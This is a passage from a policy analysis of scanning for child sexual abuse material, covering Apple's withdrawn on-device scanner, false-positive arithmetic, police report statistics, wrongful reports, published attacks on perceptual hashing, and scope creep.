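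Apple's defenders could also reasonably argue that its design made changes easier for outsiders to detect than server scanning does. A company that scans on its own servers can add targets or lower a threshold overnight, without outsiders noticing. Apple would have had to send such a change to every phone in a software update, where researchers could look for it.

Critics replied that Apple could reverse every safeguard, or a government could force it to. Abelson and colleagues argued that a small change to the software would let it report photos the owner had never uploaded, and that Apple could lower the threshold of 30 under pressure. They also doubted the rule about separate jurisdictions because friendly governments can collude, and asked what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus submitted a list together.

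Apple responded in its *Expanded Protections for Children Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) that it had refused government demands to weaken privacy before, and promised to refuse any request to expand the scanner. 9to5Mac (2021) observed that Apple could keep this promise only where the law allowed it to refuse. Chinese law had already required Apple to remove apps and to store Chinese customers' iCloud data on servers owned by a government-controlled company.

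The example from China also weakens the argument that outsiders would notice any change, because Apple made concessions there even though they were public knowledge. The scanning system's design would have made secret misuse much harder, but it offered little protection against a government willing to give its orders openly.

### From announcement to withdrawal

Apple announced the plan on 5 August 2021. Security researchers, politicians and some Apple employees criticised it, according to MacRumors (2023). MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) reported that Apple released the security review on 13 August. The technical summary Apple published with the announcement had mentioned a threshold without giving the number, so critics judged the plan for about a week without one of its most important details.

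That same month, before the scanner had launched, outsiders extracted a pre-release version of NeuralHash from software Apple had already distributed, and researchers published tools for making images with matching fingerprints. Apple had planned the second hash because it anticipated such images.

Apple postponed the launch on 3 September, according to TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo Scanning* (2023). Abelson and colleagues noted that the delay followed the attacks on NeuralHash, but Apple cited only feedback from customers, researchers and advocacy groups. One of those groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), had delivered a petition with more than 60,000 signatures.

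In December 2022, Apple abandoned the scanner. "Children can be protected without companies combing through personal data," it said in a statement. On the same day it announced that customers could choose end-to-end encryption for their iCloud backups and photos.

Apple gave its fullest explanation in August 2023, after Gardner told the company that her group would campaign for it to revive the plan. In the reply from Apple (2023), Erik Neuenschwander, its director of user privacy and child safety, wrote that Apple had found no practical way to build the system without endangering its users' security and privacy. He gave several reasons:

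- Scanning everyone's stored data would create new openings for data thieves.
- A scanner for one kind of content could lead to demands to search for other kinds, including in encrypted messages.
- A system built for one government might have to serve others, with different targets.
- Scanners on other platforms had caught innocent parents who had shared ordinary pictures of their babies.

The last reason hardly applies to Apple's own design. It searched only for known images, required about 30 matches and ended with human review, so an ordinary baby picture was very unlikely to cause a report. Neuenschwander also did not explain how thieves would exploit the scanner.

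Neuenschwander's concern about new targets is more persuasive, and it reversed Apple's earlier position. In 2021, Apple publicly answered "No" to the question of whether governments could force it to add other images to the list. Two years later, Neuenschwander asked how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured such a tool to look for political activity. He did not cite a failed safeguard or a bad test result. Apple seems to have accepted its critics' view that the safeguards would not withstand government pressure, although commercial damage from the backlash may also have influenced the decision to withdraw the system.

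Apple never ran the system on customers' photos, so nobody knows how many offenders it would have found. Gardner wrote that the system had promised to eradicate millions of abuse images from iCloud, but that remains untested. The published error rates come only from Apple's own trials.

### The nudity warnings that Apple kept

Apple announced a second scanner, Communication Safety, at the same time, and Abelson and colleagues thought the joint announcement may have confused the public debate. Communication Safety launched in the United States in December 2021. It uses a classifier on the phone to recognise nudity in pictures that a child receives or tries to send. The phone blurs the picture, warns the child and offers help.

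Communication Safety has no list of known images and sends no reports to Apple or the police. Under the original plan, parents of children under 13 could choose to be notified if their child viewed or sent a picture despite a warning. New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple’s Concerning Privacy Changes* relays advocates' fears that this could expose gay and transgender children to abusive parents. The current feature notifies nobody, according to the version of Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* online in January 2026, although the phone can ask for a family passcode before it shows or sends the picture.

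Apple has since turned Communication Safety on by default for children and extended it to video. If its classifier makes a mistake, a child sees an unnecessary warning, whereas a mistake by the abandoned scanner could have led to an adult losing their account and facing a police inquiry. But Communication Safety does not find adults who collect abuse images, which was the scanner's purpose.

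## How many innocent people does an accurate scanner flag?

A scanner can pass 99.9% of innocent photos and still be wrong about more than 99.9% of the photos it flags. This happens when illegal photos are so rare that the 0.1% of innocent photos flagged by mistake far outnumber them. The number of innocent people who come under suspicion depends on how common illegal material is, how many matches the operator requires before acting, and how good the software is.

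### Working out precision

A scanner's precision (the share of its flags that are correct) follows from the base rate, the false positive rate and the detection rate (the share of illegal items it flags).

precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

The top line counts the correct flags, as a share of everything scanned. The bottom line adds the wrong ones.

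As an illustration, suppose a service scans a billion items and one in a million is illegal. That makes 1,000 illegal items, of which the scanner finds 90%, or 900. The other 999,999,000 items are innocent, and the number of wrong flags depends on the false positive rate:

| False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (one in a thousand) | 900 | about 1,000,000 | 0.09% |
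| One in a million | 900 | about 1,000 | 47% |
| One in a billion | 900 | about 1 | 99.9% |

If the scanner in the top row caught all 1,000 illegal items, its precision would rise only from 0.09% to 0.1%. For most of its flags to be correct, a scanner needs a false positive rate below roughly the base rate times the detection rate, which here is 0.9 in a million.

An operator can also improve precision by scanning a group of people with a higher share of illegal items. If one item in a thousand were illegal, the scanner in the top row would reach 47% precision. Vera Wilde, a researcher at the Charité hospital in Berlin, points out in *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* (Internet Policy Review) that the choice between scanning suspects and scanning everyone sets the base rate. This is a statistical argument for the targeted searches that the European Parliament prefers, separate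 from the privacy argument.

Wilde also reported figures from ZAC NRW, the central cybercrime unit of prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia. The unit researched classifiers for sorting material that police have already seized from suspects, and found false positive rates of 5 to 7%. The classifiers flagged pictures of babies in nappies and of flowers.

On a seized computer, such a classifier may still save a lot of work. Suppose the computer holds 10,000 pictures, 1,000 of them illegal, and the classifier finds 90% of these with a false positive rate of 6%. The investigator would get 900 correct flags and 540 wrong ones, and could start with those 1,440 pictures instead of all 10,000. On the billion items in the earlier example, the same classifier would also produce 900 correct flags, but with 60 million wrong ones.

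These rates don't predict how a compulsory scanner would perform. The prosecutors' classifiers are research systems. Their developers tuned them to miss as little as possible, because in a search of seized material, missing evidence is worse than a false alarm. A company scanning the public would choose a stricter setting, which would raise fewer false alarms but miss more images.

### What "99% accurate" can mean

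Official documents sometimes treat precision and the false positive rate as if one implied the other. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), its second review of voluntary scanning, states that a classifier from Thorn, an organisation that makes detection software, can be set to 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate".

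The two figures agree only if roughly a tenth of the scanned items are illegal. A test collection may well contain that many, since developers need plenty of illegal images to measure how many the classifier finds. The share on a messaging service is lower. If one item in a million is illegal, a false positive rate of 0.1% gives a precision of 0.09%, as shown in the top row of the table.

The term "accuracy" causes even more confusion. In 2022, the European commissioner Ylva Johansson wrote that scanners had accuracy rates "significantly above 90%". The EFF misquoted this as a false positive rate above 90%, and warned that millions of innocent messages would be flagged. Whether the warning was right depends on what Johansson's figure measured. In the billion-item example, a scanner that passes 90% of innocent items wrongly flags 100 million of them, while a scanner whose flags are 90% correct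 wrongly flags only 100.

Researchers also often use "accuracy" to mean the share of all decisions that are correct. The European Commission cites a research review in which software for detecting grooming reached 92% on this measure. But if only one item in a million is illegal, a program that never flagged anything would score 99.9999%.

### How well does matching known images work?

Microsoft's published figures give a rough base rate for its services. The company scanned 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified more than 26,000 as CSAM, or about 2.7 in a million. The true share is somewhat higher if its scanners missed any. LinkedIn found one illegal image that year among more than 22 million images and 2 million videos from the EU. One in a million is therefore a reasonable assumption for services like these, though encrypted services, where nobody can scan, may have a higher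 rate.

If Microsoft had scanned its 9.6 billion items with a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would have wrongly flagged nearly 10 million. Its tools evidently do much better, because even if all 26,000 identifications had been mistakes, that would be fewer than three errors per million items. However, human reviewers may have removed other mistakes before Microsoft counted its identifications.

Supporters of scanning respond to warnings about false positives by arguing that matching known images produces errors far less often than classifiers do. The Commission cites an estimate, based on testing, that Microsoft's PhotoDNA produces no more than one false positive in 50 billion. At that rate, Microsoft would expect one false match every five years. Independent researchers haven't been able to test such a claim because they have had no access to the operational database, but the companies'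 reports to the Commission offer some evidence from real use.

| Company | Error figure for 2024 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Items flagged by hash matching that human reviewers did not confirm |
| Meta | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) | Items restored, with penalties reversed, out of all items Meta acted on |
| Yubo | 13% | Cases automatically flagged as grooming on which moderators took no action |
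| Microsoft | None | It said it had too little data |

None of these figures is a false positive rate, although the Commission presents them as false positives. Google's figure means that 99.5% of its flags were correct. To calculate a false positive rate, an outsider would also need to know how many items each company scanned, which neither Google nor Meta disclosed.

Google's result is good evidence for the supporters' reply, since its reviewers confirmed all but ten of the flagged items. Meta's is weaker because it counts only mistakes reversed on appeal, which leaves out any that users didn't appeal. Users appealed about 76,900 of Meta's decisions in 2024, roughly 5% of the total.

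Hash matching has also had much worse results. LinkedIn reported 75 accounts to EU authorities in the second half of 2021 because their files matched known material, but manual review confirmed only 31, according to the EFF. The numbers are small, and the EFF did not explain what went wrong with the other 44. Even an exact match can flag an innocent person if the picture should never have been on the list.

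Yubo's error figure for the harder tasks of finding new images and grooming was 13%, down from 20% the year before, which looks respectable for such work. But Yubo is an app where young people meet strangers, so grooming is probably much more common there than in an ordinary messaging app. If the same detector were used on an app where grooming was a hundred times rarer, its precision would fall from 87% to about 6%, even if it classified each conversation just as well.

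### Waiting for several matches

Apple's abandoned system would have taken no action until an account had about 30 matches. Requiring several matches can protect innocent people even when the scanner makes a fair number of mistakes.

Suppose a customer stores 10,000 innocent photos and the scanner wrongly matches one photo in a million. That gives 0.01 false matches per customer on average, so about one such customer in a hundred will have at least one. If the errors are independent, meaning that one false match doesn't change the chance of another, the chance of at least *k* false matches is roughly 0.01<sup>*k*</sup> divided by the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*. For two matches, that is 0.01 × 0.01 ÷ 2, or one in 20,000.

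| Matches needed before action | Innocent accounts flagged, per million |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 10,000 |
| 2 | about 50 |
| 3 | about 0.2 |
| 30 | effectively none |

The chance of 30 independent false matches is below one in 10^92. The threshold would still catch most large collections of known images. Someone with 1,000 listed images would have about 900 matches if the scanner detected 90% of them.

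The chance of wrongly flagging a customer also depends on the size of their library. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, a customer with 10,000 photos would have ten false matches on average, and the chance of reaching the threshold of 30 would be about one in four million. A customer with 30,000 photos would average 30 false matches, and about half of such customers would reach the threshold. An operator therefore has to set the threshold high enough to protect customers with the largest libraries.

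Errors on real photos are often not independent. A parent who holds down the shutter button at a paddling pool may take 30 nearly identical pictures in a few seconds. If the scanner wrongly matches one, it will probably match the others too.

Suppose the 10,000 photos consist entirely of such bursts, about 333 of them, and the scanner makes the same decision about every photo in a burst. If it wrongly flags one burst in a million, about 333 of every million innocent accounts would reach the threshold of 30. Real libraries are more varied, but the example shows that the tiny probability in the table depends almost entirely on the assumption that errors are independent. False matches created on purpose also break that assumption.

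Apple set its threshold higher than ordinary errors required. At the rate Apple measured in its trials, three false matches in 100 million photos, a threshold of four would have kept the risk for a library of 10,000 photos below one in a trillion, if the errors were independent. The higher threshold allowed for larger libraries and worse error rates.

An operator can handle bursts by counting near-identical pictures as one match. This helps less with a classifier, which may flag the same subject in many different pictures. A parent who photographs a child's rash every day for a month could produce 30 distinct pictures that all resemble illegal material. Thresholds also suit collections of known images better than urgent cases, where a single new image or conversation may be the only sign that a child is in danger.

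### Correct matches that lead to no case

Police figures look much worse than the companies'. Germany's federal police office, the Bundeskriminalamt (BKA), received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024, according to *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). Of these, 106,353 (52%) were criminally relevant under German law and 99,375 were not.

The year before was similar: just under half of the 180,287 reports Germany received in 2023 were relevant (89,336), according to a government answer published by the Bundestag (2025), the German parliament. Meister (2026) reported in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* that the BKA was still getting more than 500 reports a day in June 2026, about half of them not criminally relevant. Donata Vogtschmidt, a member of the Bundestag for the Left party, called nearly half of the reports false.

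That goes beyond the figures, which count reports that did not describe a crime in Germany, for whatever reason. American companies send their reports to an American organisation, and their rules may cover pictures that are legal in another country. Sweden likewise told the Commission that not all the reports it receives describe crimes under Swedish law. Some of the 99,375 German reports were no doubt detector errors, but the published figures don't show how many.

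A scanner can also flag an innocent person when it correctly identifies an illegal picture. In 2024, prosecutors at ZAC NRW decided against opening about 2,300 investigations because they judged the suspects innocent. Hijackers had taken over the suspects' social media accounts and used them to post abuse material, which the detectors correctly flagged. Markus Hartmann, who heads the unit, gave Wilde this number but not the total number of referrals that year, so an error rate can't be calculated from it.

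In other cases, the account's owner did send the picture, but not out of sexual interest in children. According to the EFF, Facebook studied 150 accounts reported to the authorities and found that 75% had shared images without malice, for reasons such as outrage or poor humour. Sharing such an image may still be a crime and may hurt the child in it, but reporting a parent who shared it out of outrage doesn't help police find an abuser.

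Better detection software would not prevent any of these outcomes. A perfect image scanner would still have flagged the hijacked accounts. The share of reported people who are guilty can therefore be considerably lower than a company's precision figure, which measures the share of flagged pictures that are illegal. For someone whose account was hijacked, an accurate match may be as damaging as a mistaken one.

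### The father who photographed his son

The best-known wrongful report began in February 2021, when a stay-at-home father in San Francisco noticed that his toddler's penis was swollen and painful. The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) identified him only as Mark. Medical professionals had asked for pictures of the area, and Mark took photos with his phone to track the problem. The phone automatically copied them to Google's servers, where the company's software flagged them as child abuse.

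Google disabled Mark's account within days and reported him, without first asking for an explanation. Its employees also looked through his whole collection of photos of family and friends. The San Francisco police investigated and found "no crime committed". Mark sent Google the document that cleared him, but the company refused to restore his account. The Daily Beast's *Google Brought Cops Down on Dad Who Took Medical Pics* reports that he lost his contacts, emails, photos and phone plan, nearly a decade of his digital life.

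Google accused a second father, in Houston, within a day of accusing Mark. Both men had photographed infections for medical professionals, and the police cleared them both.

Because Mark had just taken his photos, they could not have been on any list of known images. A classifier must have flagged them, and human review failed to correct the mistake. The photos did show a naked child's genitals. They were innocent because of why he took them, which nobody could see in the pictures. A second reviewer with only the same pictures might well have made the same decision.

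The New York Times found at least two such cases. Google filed more than 600,000 reports in 2021 and disabled more than 270,000 accounts, according to IAPP's *Google child abuse image detecting tool reports parents sending medical photos* (2022). These figures can't give an error rate, because the newspaper could count only the cases it found, and few parents would want to tell a reporter that the police had investigated them for child abuse. The EFF guessed that Google might have wrongly accused hundreds or thousands of people. If one in 200 of the disabled accounts belonged to an innocent person, Google wrongly disabled about 1,350 accounts that year.

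Google's more recent figures also suggest that its reviewers miss some mistakes. In the EU in 2024, the reviewers rejected ten of the items that hash matching had flagged, but Google reinstated 19 suspended accounts after 216 appeals. Google did not explain the reinstatements, and some may have involved hijacked accounts. Its error figure of 0.54% does not count the people whose accounts it reinstated.

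### What human review can fix, and what it costs

Review removes most wrong flags before they reach the police, but the number left depends on how many the scanner raised. Suppose reviewers confirm every flagged illegal item in the billion-item example and wrongly confirm 1% of the innocent ones. If the scanner has a false positive rate of one in a million, reviewers see about 1,000 innocent items and pass on ten, along with the 900 illegal ones. About 99% of the reports are then correct. If the scanner's rate is 0.1%, the same reviewers pass on 10,000 innocent items along with the same 900 illegal ones, and only about 8% of the reports are correct.

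Even that calculation probably overestimates how well the worse scanner's reviewers would do. They would look at more than 1,100 innocent pictures for each illegal one, and people become less careful when they almost never find what they are looking for.

A large company could afford the labour. Reviewing a million wrong flags at a minute per picture would take about 16,700 hours, or ten people working for a year. A service with Microsoft's volume would need nearly a hundred people. The authorities that receive the reports have less spare capacity.

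At ZAC NRW, 13 prosecutors completed about 14,800 investigations in 2025, more than 1,100 each. A prosecutor had to read each of the 2,300 hijacking files before dropping it. Sweden ran a national operation in 2023 to deal with reports that its police had set aside, some since 2018. The number of reports also overwhelmed BKA officials, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*. Delays like these can hurt children as well as suspects, because a report about ongoing abuse may be among those waiting.

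### How many children do the reports help?

The Commission acknowledged that it could not calculate how many children the companies' reports had helped to identify. It wrote in its review that thousands of children were identified between 2022 and 2024 and that voluntary reporting appears to protect a large number of them. Its table adds up to 22,473 identified children for 2024, but Germany reported 19,344 of these, and the German figure includes children whose cases had nothing to do with the internet.

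Some smaller countries kept more useful records. Austria identified 25 children from NCMEC reports over the three years and received about 44,300 reports in that time. That is about one child for every 1,770 reports. The ratio understates the benefit, since reports can also lead to arrests and to the removal of images of victims who live elsewhere.

Breyer objected in *Chat control evaluation report* that the Commission could not connect scanning with convictions. This is true for the EU as a whole, but Sweden recorded 232 convictions related to NCMEC reports over the three years, and Estonia 18. Germany's BKA forwarded about 16,000 cases from its 2024 reports to state authorities. One case can combine many reports about the same person, so relevant reports beyond that number were not necessarily useless.

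The Commission could not say definitively whether voluntary scanning was proportionate, but it wrote that nothing indicated it was disproportionate. That is weak reassurance because the data could have revealed so little. Critics can't use the same data to show that scanning is ineffective, either.

The figures also don't separate rescues that began with a known image from those that began with a new one. Romania reported that it had identified no Romanian victims, and said this was because most of the material was already known internationally. Known images can still lead police to a person who is abusing a child, but new images are more likely to show a victim nobody has found. Supporters' best evidence on accuracy comes from matching known images, while their strongest argument about rescuing children often depends on classifiers, which make more mistakes.

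## What happens when people try to evade or misuse a scanner?

Researchers have altered images so that scanners miss them, and have made harmless images that scanners flag as illegal. There are no good public figures on how often criminals use either technique. The documented misuse is cruder and involves real abuse images. According to Abelson and colleagues, harassers send these images to journalists and then report the journalists to the authorities. Hijackers have also posted such images from other people's accounts.

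The error rates in the previous section are for cases where nobody is trying to fool the scanner. If someone is, the results depend on their goal and how closely they can study the scanner.

### Why the detector's location matters

To defeat a detector, an opponent has to learn how it responds to different content. If the detector runs on a company's server, an outsider can only send content through the service and see what happens. The company can limit the number of attempts, watch for people who seem to be testing the detector, and change it unannounced. But if the detector runs on phones, its opponents have a copy, which they can study and run any number of times without the company finding out.

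Outsiders took barely two weeks to reverse engineer Apple's NeuralHash. Kamara and colleagues wrote that the risk of attack partly explains why PhotoDNA is not public and does not run on users' devices.

Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson defended on-device scanning in detail in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022). They were then technical directors at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the country's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, but the paper did not represent government policy. They conceded that moving detection to billions of devices "certainly admits new attacks", but thought operators could manage the risks in most cases.

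Running a detector on a server doesn't make it safe, though the evidence is mixed. Abelson and colleagues cited experiments in which altered images got past scanners that allowed only limited queries. But *Assessing the Adversarial Security of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms* (2024) found that PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash resisted attacks when there were realistic limits on queries and on how much attackers could distort an image. That result supports keeping detectors on servers, because a company can't limit queries to software on someone else's phone.

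A list of fingerprints stored on phones could also expose victims. Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026), in *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, recovered the rough shapes of pictures from their PhotoDNA fingerprints, although PhotoDNA's designer had claimed this was impossible. Abelson and colleagues thought Apple's fingerprints were much less vulnerable because they are shorter.

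### Getting illegal images past the scanner

Evasion leaves offenders undetected and lets images of abuse keep circulating. Abelson and colleagues report that in 2021 Jain and two co-authors altered 99.9% of their test images enough to avoid a match while preserving their content. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) found NeuralHash vulnerable to both evasion and forced matches. Deryck and co-authors reported success rates at or near 100% for both kinds of attack on PhotoDNA. According to CyberInsider, Microsoft confirmed that at least some of these attacks affect the version now in use.

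Classifiers had the same weakness in 2021. Abelson and colleagues wrote that someone with access to a model could alter almost any content to evade it, and that most proposed defences had either failed or made the model perform significantly worse.

Loosening the threshold for a match is impractical, because a scanner set loosely enough to catch the copies in the 2021 experiment would have flagged far more images than people could review.

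Evasion also lowers a scanner's precision, because the scanner catches fewer illegal items but still flags as many innocent people. In the earlier example of a billion items, a scanner with a false positive rate of one in a million made 900 correct flags and about 1,000 wrong ones. If the senders of half the illegal items learned to evade it, the correct flags would fall to 450, the wrong ones would stay at about 1,000, and precision would drop from 47% to 31%.

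### Making the scanner flag someone innocent

Within 48 hours after NeuralHash's code was published, anonymous people had made several pictures whose fingerprints matched those of other pictures they had chosen. An attacker could use such forgeries to get an enemy reported, or use many of them to overwhelm the reviewers. Children would suffer if reports of real abuse had to wait.

Some collisions are less dangerous, because two pictures that share a fingerprint cause a false match only if one of them is on the list. Matching a particular listed picture is generally harder than finding any two that agree. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found different faces with the same NeuralHash far sooner than the fingerprint's length would suggest. This makes accidental errors more worrying, since people's photo libraries are full of faces, but it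 doesn't show that anyone could match a chosen abuse image. The 2026 work on PhotoDNA is more serious because it did produce matches for chosen images.

An attacker who forges matches can choose the victim and send as many pictures as the operator's threshold requires, whereas ordinary false positives mostly affect people nobody has singled out. Levy and Robinson underrated the attacker when they treated forged matches as equivalent to ordinary false positives, which the reporting process already allows for.

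Real abuse images may be a greater danger to innocent people than forged ones, because every check will correctly find them illegal. The hijacking cases that German prosecutors dropped involved real images. Protection has to come from the rules on what happens after a match. Ofcom's new rules, due to take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them, require platforms to ban adults who share CSAM. Martin reported that the rules allow exceptions for victims and potentially for people who promptly report unwanted images, since harassers might send them such material.

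### Changing what the scanner looks for

Someone who can tamper with the list, or with the data used to train a classifier, doesn't need to fool the scanner. They can remove entries to protect offenders, or add entries to search for people who have done nothing illegal. Levy and Robinson thought it sensible to assume that at least one person involved in managing the databases has a sexual interest in children, because no vetting process catches everyone.

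*Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (Hooda, 2022) tested whether someone could use phones to watch a place by corrupting the scanner's list. With 5% of the entries corrupted, this worked more than 40% of the time. NCMEC alone has shared more than nine million fingerprints, according to Internet Policy Review, so corrupting the same proportion of its list would take about 450,000 false entries. A lone insider would struggle to hide that many, but a government that controlled a curator might manage it. The paper also found that scanners that detected illegal material more robustly were more useful for surveillance, so strengthening a scanner against evasion can also make it more dangerous if someone misuses it.

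Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023) showed in *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose* that a supplier of the fingerprinting software could hide in it a second function that recognises one particular person's face. Adding a single illegal-looking image to the list was enough to switch the function on.

The 2023 experiment exposes a gap in the usual proposal for checking lists. Like Apple, Levy and Robinson proposed a published code for the list and an outside audit. Their audit would confirm that the list contains only abuse images. An auditor would notice a photo of a protest, but the entry in the experiment would look like it belonged, so the auditor would also have to examine the fingerprinting software and how its developers trained it.

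### Have newer fingerprints solved the problem?

PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash all date from 2021 or earlier, and researchers have since designed fingerprints to resist attacks. *CertPHash* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper, describes a method that trains a neural network to withstand evasion and collisions. According to RWTH Aachen's *Paper in USENIX Security*, the method also allows provable guarantees of that resistance. *CertPHash* reports strong performance in detecting illicit content.

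Guarantees of this kind are typically proofs that no change below a stated size can defeat the system. They are stronger evidence than a test, which covers only the attacks that the testers thought of. A regulator with robustness criteria, as Britain has for accreditation, could ask for them. They don't cover larger changes, and they can't stop someone from tampering with the list or planting a real abuse image.

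Better designs also help only once companies adopt them. PhotoDNA is still widely deployed, and so is NeuralHash, which Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel say remains on all Apple devices for a purpose the company has not disclosed.

Even if nobody could evade fingerprint matching, it would find only images already on a list. Kamara and colleagues cited a study in which 84% of reported abuse images had been reported only once, which suggests much of the material is new to the people who compile the lists.

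### What a second check, human review and updates can do

Apple's planned second fingerprint was a good defense against forged matches because attackers could not have studied it. Suppose attackers send a million forgeries and one in a thousand passes the second check. At a minute per picture, reviewers would need about 17 hours to look at the ones that pass, instead of about 16,700 hours to look at them all.

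The second check doesn't catch evasion, because the server only checks pictures the phone has flagged. Using several fingerprints on the phone may not help much either. Abelson and colleagues cited research in which alterations that confused one fingerprint were likely to confuse many others.

Human review also works well against forgeries, since a person can see that a picture is harmless. Levy and Robinson pointed out that reports from American companies usually go through the company's moderator, then NCMEC, then the national police. A few companies skip moderator review. Review offers much less protection against real images planted on a victim, and it fails if attackers can overwhelm the reviewers.

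Review protects against a corrupted list only if the reviewers are independent of whoever corrupted it. Even then, the review may come too late. Levy and Robinson noted that someone who can see which accounts produce matches could learn who sends a certain kind of picture without opening any of the pictures.

Frequent updates let an operator repair a weakness after someone finds it. Abelson and colleagues suggested that a contested scanner might need new lists daily, as spam filters do. An operator can update a scanner on a server immediately, but an update to a scanner on phones has to reach every device, and many Android manufacturers stop updating models they no longer sell. Each update also gives opponents the new version to study. Replacing the fingerprinting method takes even longer, because the curators have to compute a new list from their original images.

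Critics also worry that someone could tamper with a scanner through its updates. French and Dutch police took over Encrochat, a chat app used by drug dealers, by subverting its update server to send users a doctored version. Levy and Robinson replied that a scanner built into an app would get the same maintenance as the rest of the app, and that people already trust operating systems and antivirus programs with greater access to their devices. This is a fair answer to the claim that scanners are uniquely hard to maintain, but it is less convincing on tampering, because a scanner already has a way to report what it finds and an attacker would have less to add.

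### Do most offenders try to evade?

A scanner that a skilled opponent can defeat may still catch many people who never try to evade it. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that abundant evidence suggests real attackers use simple tactics, even though researchers have published many powerful attacks on machine-learning systems.

Results from existing scanners support the same view. Britain's National Crime Agency received 102,842 reports from NCMEC in 2021 and referred 20,038 of them to local police forces, where they started or contributed to investigations. Many people evidently share illegal material on services that scan for it. Those who share it out of outrage or as a bad joke have little reason to hide it from a scanner.

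However, these figures include only people who were detected, so they don't measure how many others escaped. They also come mostly from a period when offenders could be careless with few consequences, and compulsory scanning might change their behaviour. Abelson and colleagues predicted that motivated groups would move to an app without a scanner, which is the sort of simple tactic that Apruzzese and colleagues described. Most offenders wouldn't need to discover a weakness themselves, since one skilled person can publish tools for everyone else, as happened with NeuralHash.

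Levy and Robinson divided online child abuse into seven types and argued that offenders disabling the scanner on their own phones would matter in only one, the exchange of images between offenders. In grooming, for example, the child's phone would still have a working scanner, which the child is very unlikely to disable.

This is the best reply to the claim that evasion makes on-device scanning pointless, but it has two limits. First, it addresses only disabled scanners, and an altered image could also get past the scanner on the child's phone. Second, the count applies only to image scanning. Planning abuse in messages or paying to watch it live may not involve a potential victim's phone, so disabled scanners would still be a problem for text or video detection in those cases.

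The case for scanning despite evasion is therefore stronger for protecting children who are being groomed and catching careless offenders than for breaking up organised groups, which have the most reason to learn how to avoid detection.

### Secrecy also keeps out the scanner's critics

Keeping a detector secret makes it harder to attack, but it also prevents outsiders from finding its faults. Microsoft supplies its PhotoDNA detector only under a nondisclosure agreement. The tool dates from 2009, but the first full mathematical description of a function that reproduces its results appeared in 2026. For most of that time, companies and legislators relied on a detector whose design independent researchers couldn't properly examine.

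Secrecy also hides changes in what a scanner is used to find. Abelson and colleagues argued that preventing leaks from an on-device scanner is fundamentally incompatible with accountability. If the law forbids publishing the target images and a model could reveal them, the model has to stay secret too, so the public can't tell what the scanner is looking for or whether an update has added new targets.

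But a scanner's fingerprinting method can be public if it is strong enough to withstand study, even though the images on an abuse list must stay private to protect victims and comply with the law. *DINOHash*, an open-source fingerprint for tracing AI-generated images, takes this approach, and its developers describe it as auditable and resistant to attack. Openness is easier for DINOHash because a list of AI-generated images needn't contain anything illegal.

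Publishing a method for detecting abuse images is riskier, because offenders can use any flaw that outsiders find until the operator fixes it. The researchers who reconstructed PhotoDNA reduced this risk by coordinating with Microsoft before publication. A company can also give selected researchers supervised access, but the public then has to trust the company's choice of researchers and whatever it lets them report.

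## Do scanning systems spread beyond their first purpose?

Image matching has spread from child abuse to terrorism and other subjects, but the main lists of child abuse images appear to have served only their original purpose for years. Police and some governments have asked for wider scanning than legislatures have so far granted.

Critics worry that scanning systems will spread beyond their original targets or uses, a problem known as scope creep. Abelson and colleagues wrote in 2021 that "once capabilities are built, reasons will be found to make use of them." They expected that courts might require phones to block intimate images shared without consent, and that copyright owners would then sue to have pirated material blocked too.

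Their warning combines three claims:

- The technical claim is that a matcher works with any list, so a new target needs only new entries.
- The legal claim is that a government can compel a company to use a capability the company already has.
- The political claim is that extending an existing scanner costs less and meets less resistance than introducing the first one.

Any of these can be true without the others. For example, it might be technically easy to make a scanner search for political leaflets in a country whose courts would never allow it.

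### When does one decision lead to another?

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the American law professor Eugene Volokh defined a slippery slope broadly, as any case where one decision, which a person may like, makes it materially more likely that other people will later make a second decision, which that person opposes. He argued that the risk depends on whether enough voters, legislators or judges will draw a line between the two decisions, not just on whether someone could draw a sensible one.

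In one of his examples, which is close to scanning, a city considers putting video cameras on its street lamps. Suppose 20% of voters oppose all cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want cameras with it. Cameras are expensive, and 30% of each of the last two groups would vote no for that reason. A proposal for cameras with face recognition gets 42% of the vote and fails, but plain cameras get 56% and pass. A few years later, with the cameras in place, adding face recognition costs almost nothing, and it passes with 60%. No one's views on surveillance have changed, but the voters who wanted only plain cameras have helped bring about the face recognition they opposed.

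A first use of scanning can lead to a second by making it cheaper, but only if the first pays for something the second needs and enough people opposed the second only because of its cost. On-device scanning meets the first condition because it leaves behind installed software, a way to update it and a channel for reports. It is less clear that it meets the second, because many European opponents object to searching the messages of people under no suspicion, whatever the software costs.

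Volokh described other mechanisms that bear on scanning. A first step can remove a legal obstacle, as when a register of gun owners gives police grounds to search homes they could not otherwise have entered. It can also create an enforcement problem that invites a stricter law. When Volokh defended cameras that photograph drivers who run red lights, readers pointed out that drivers would wear hats and sunglasses, which would lead to demands to fine the car's owner instead. Similarly, if a law required messaging apps to scan, offenders might move to apps that didn't, and the obvious next demand would be for a scanner in the phone's operating system.

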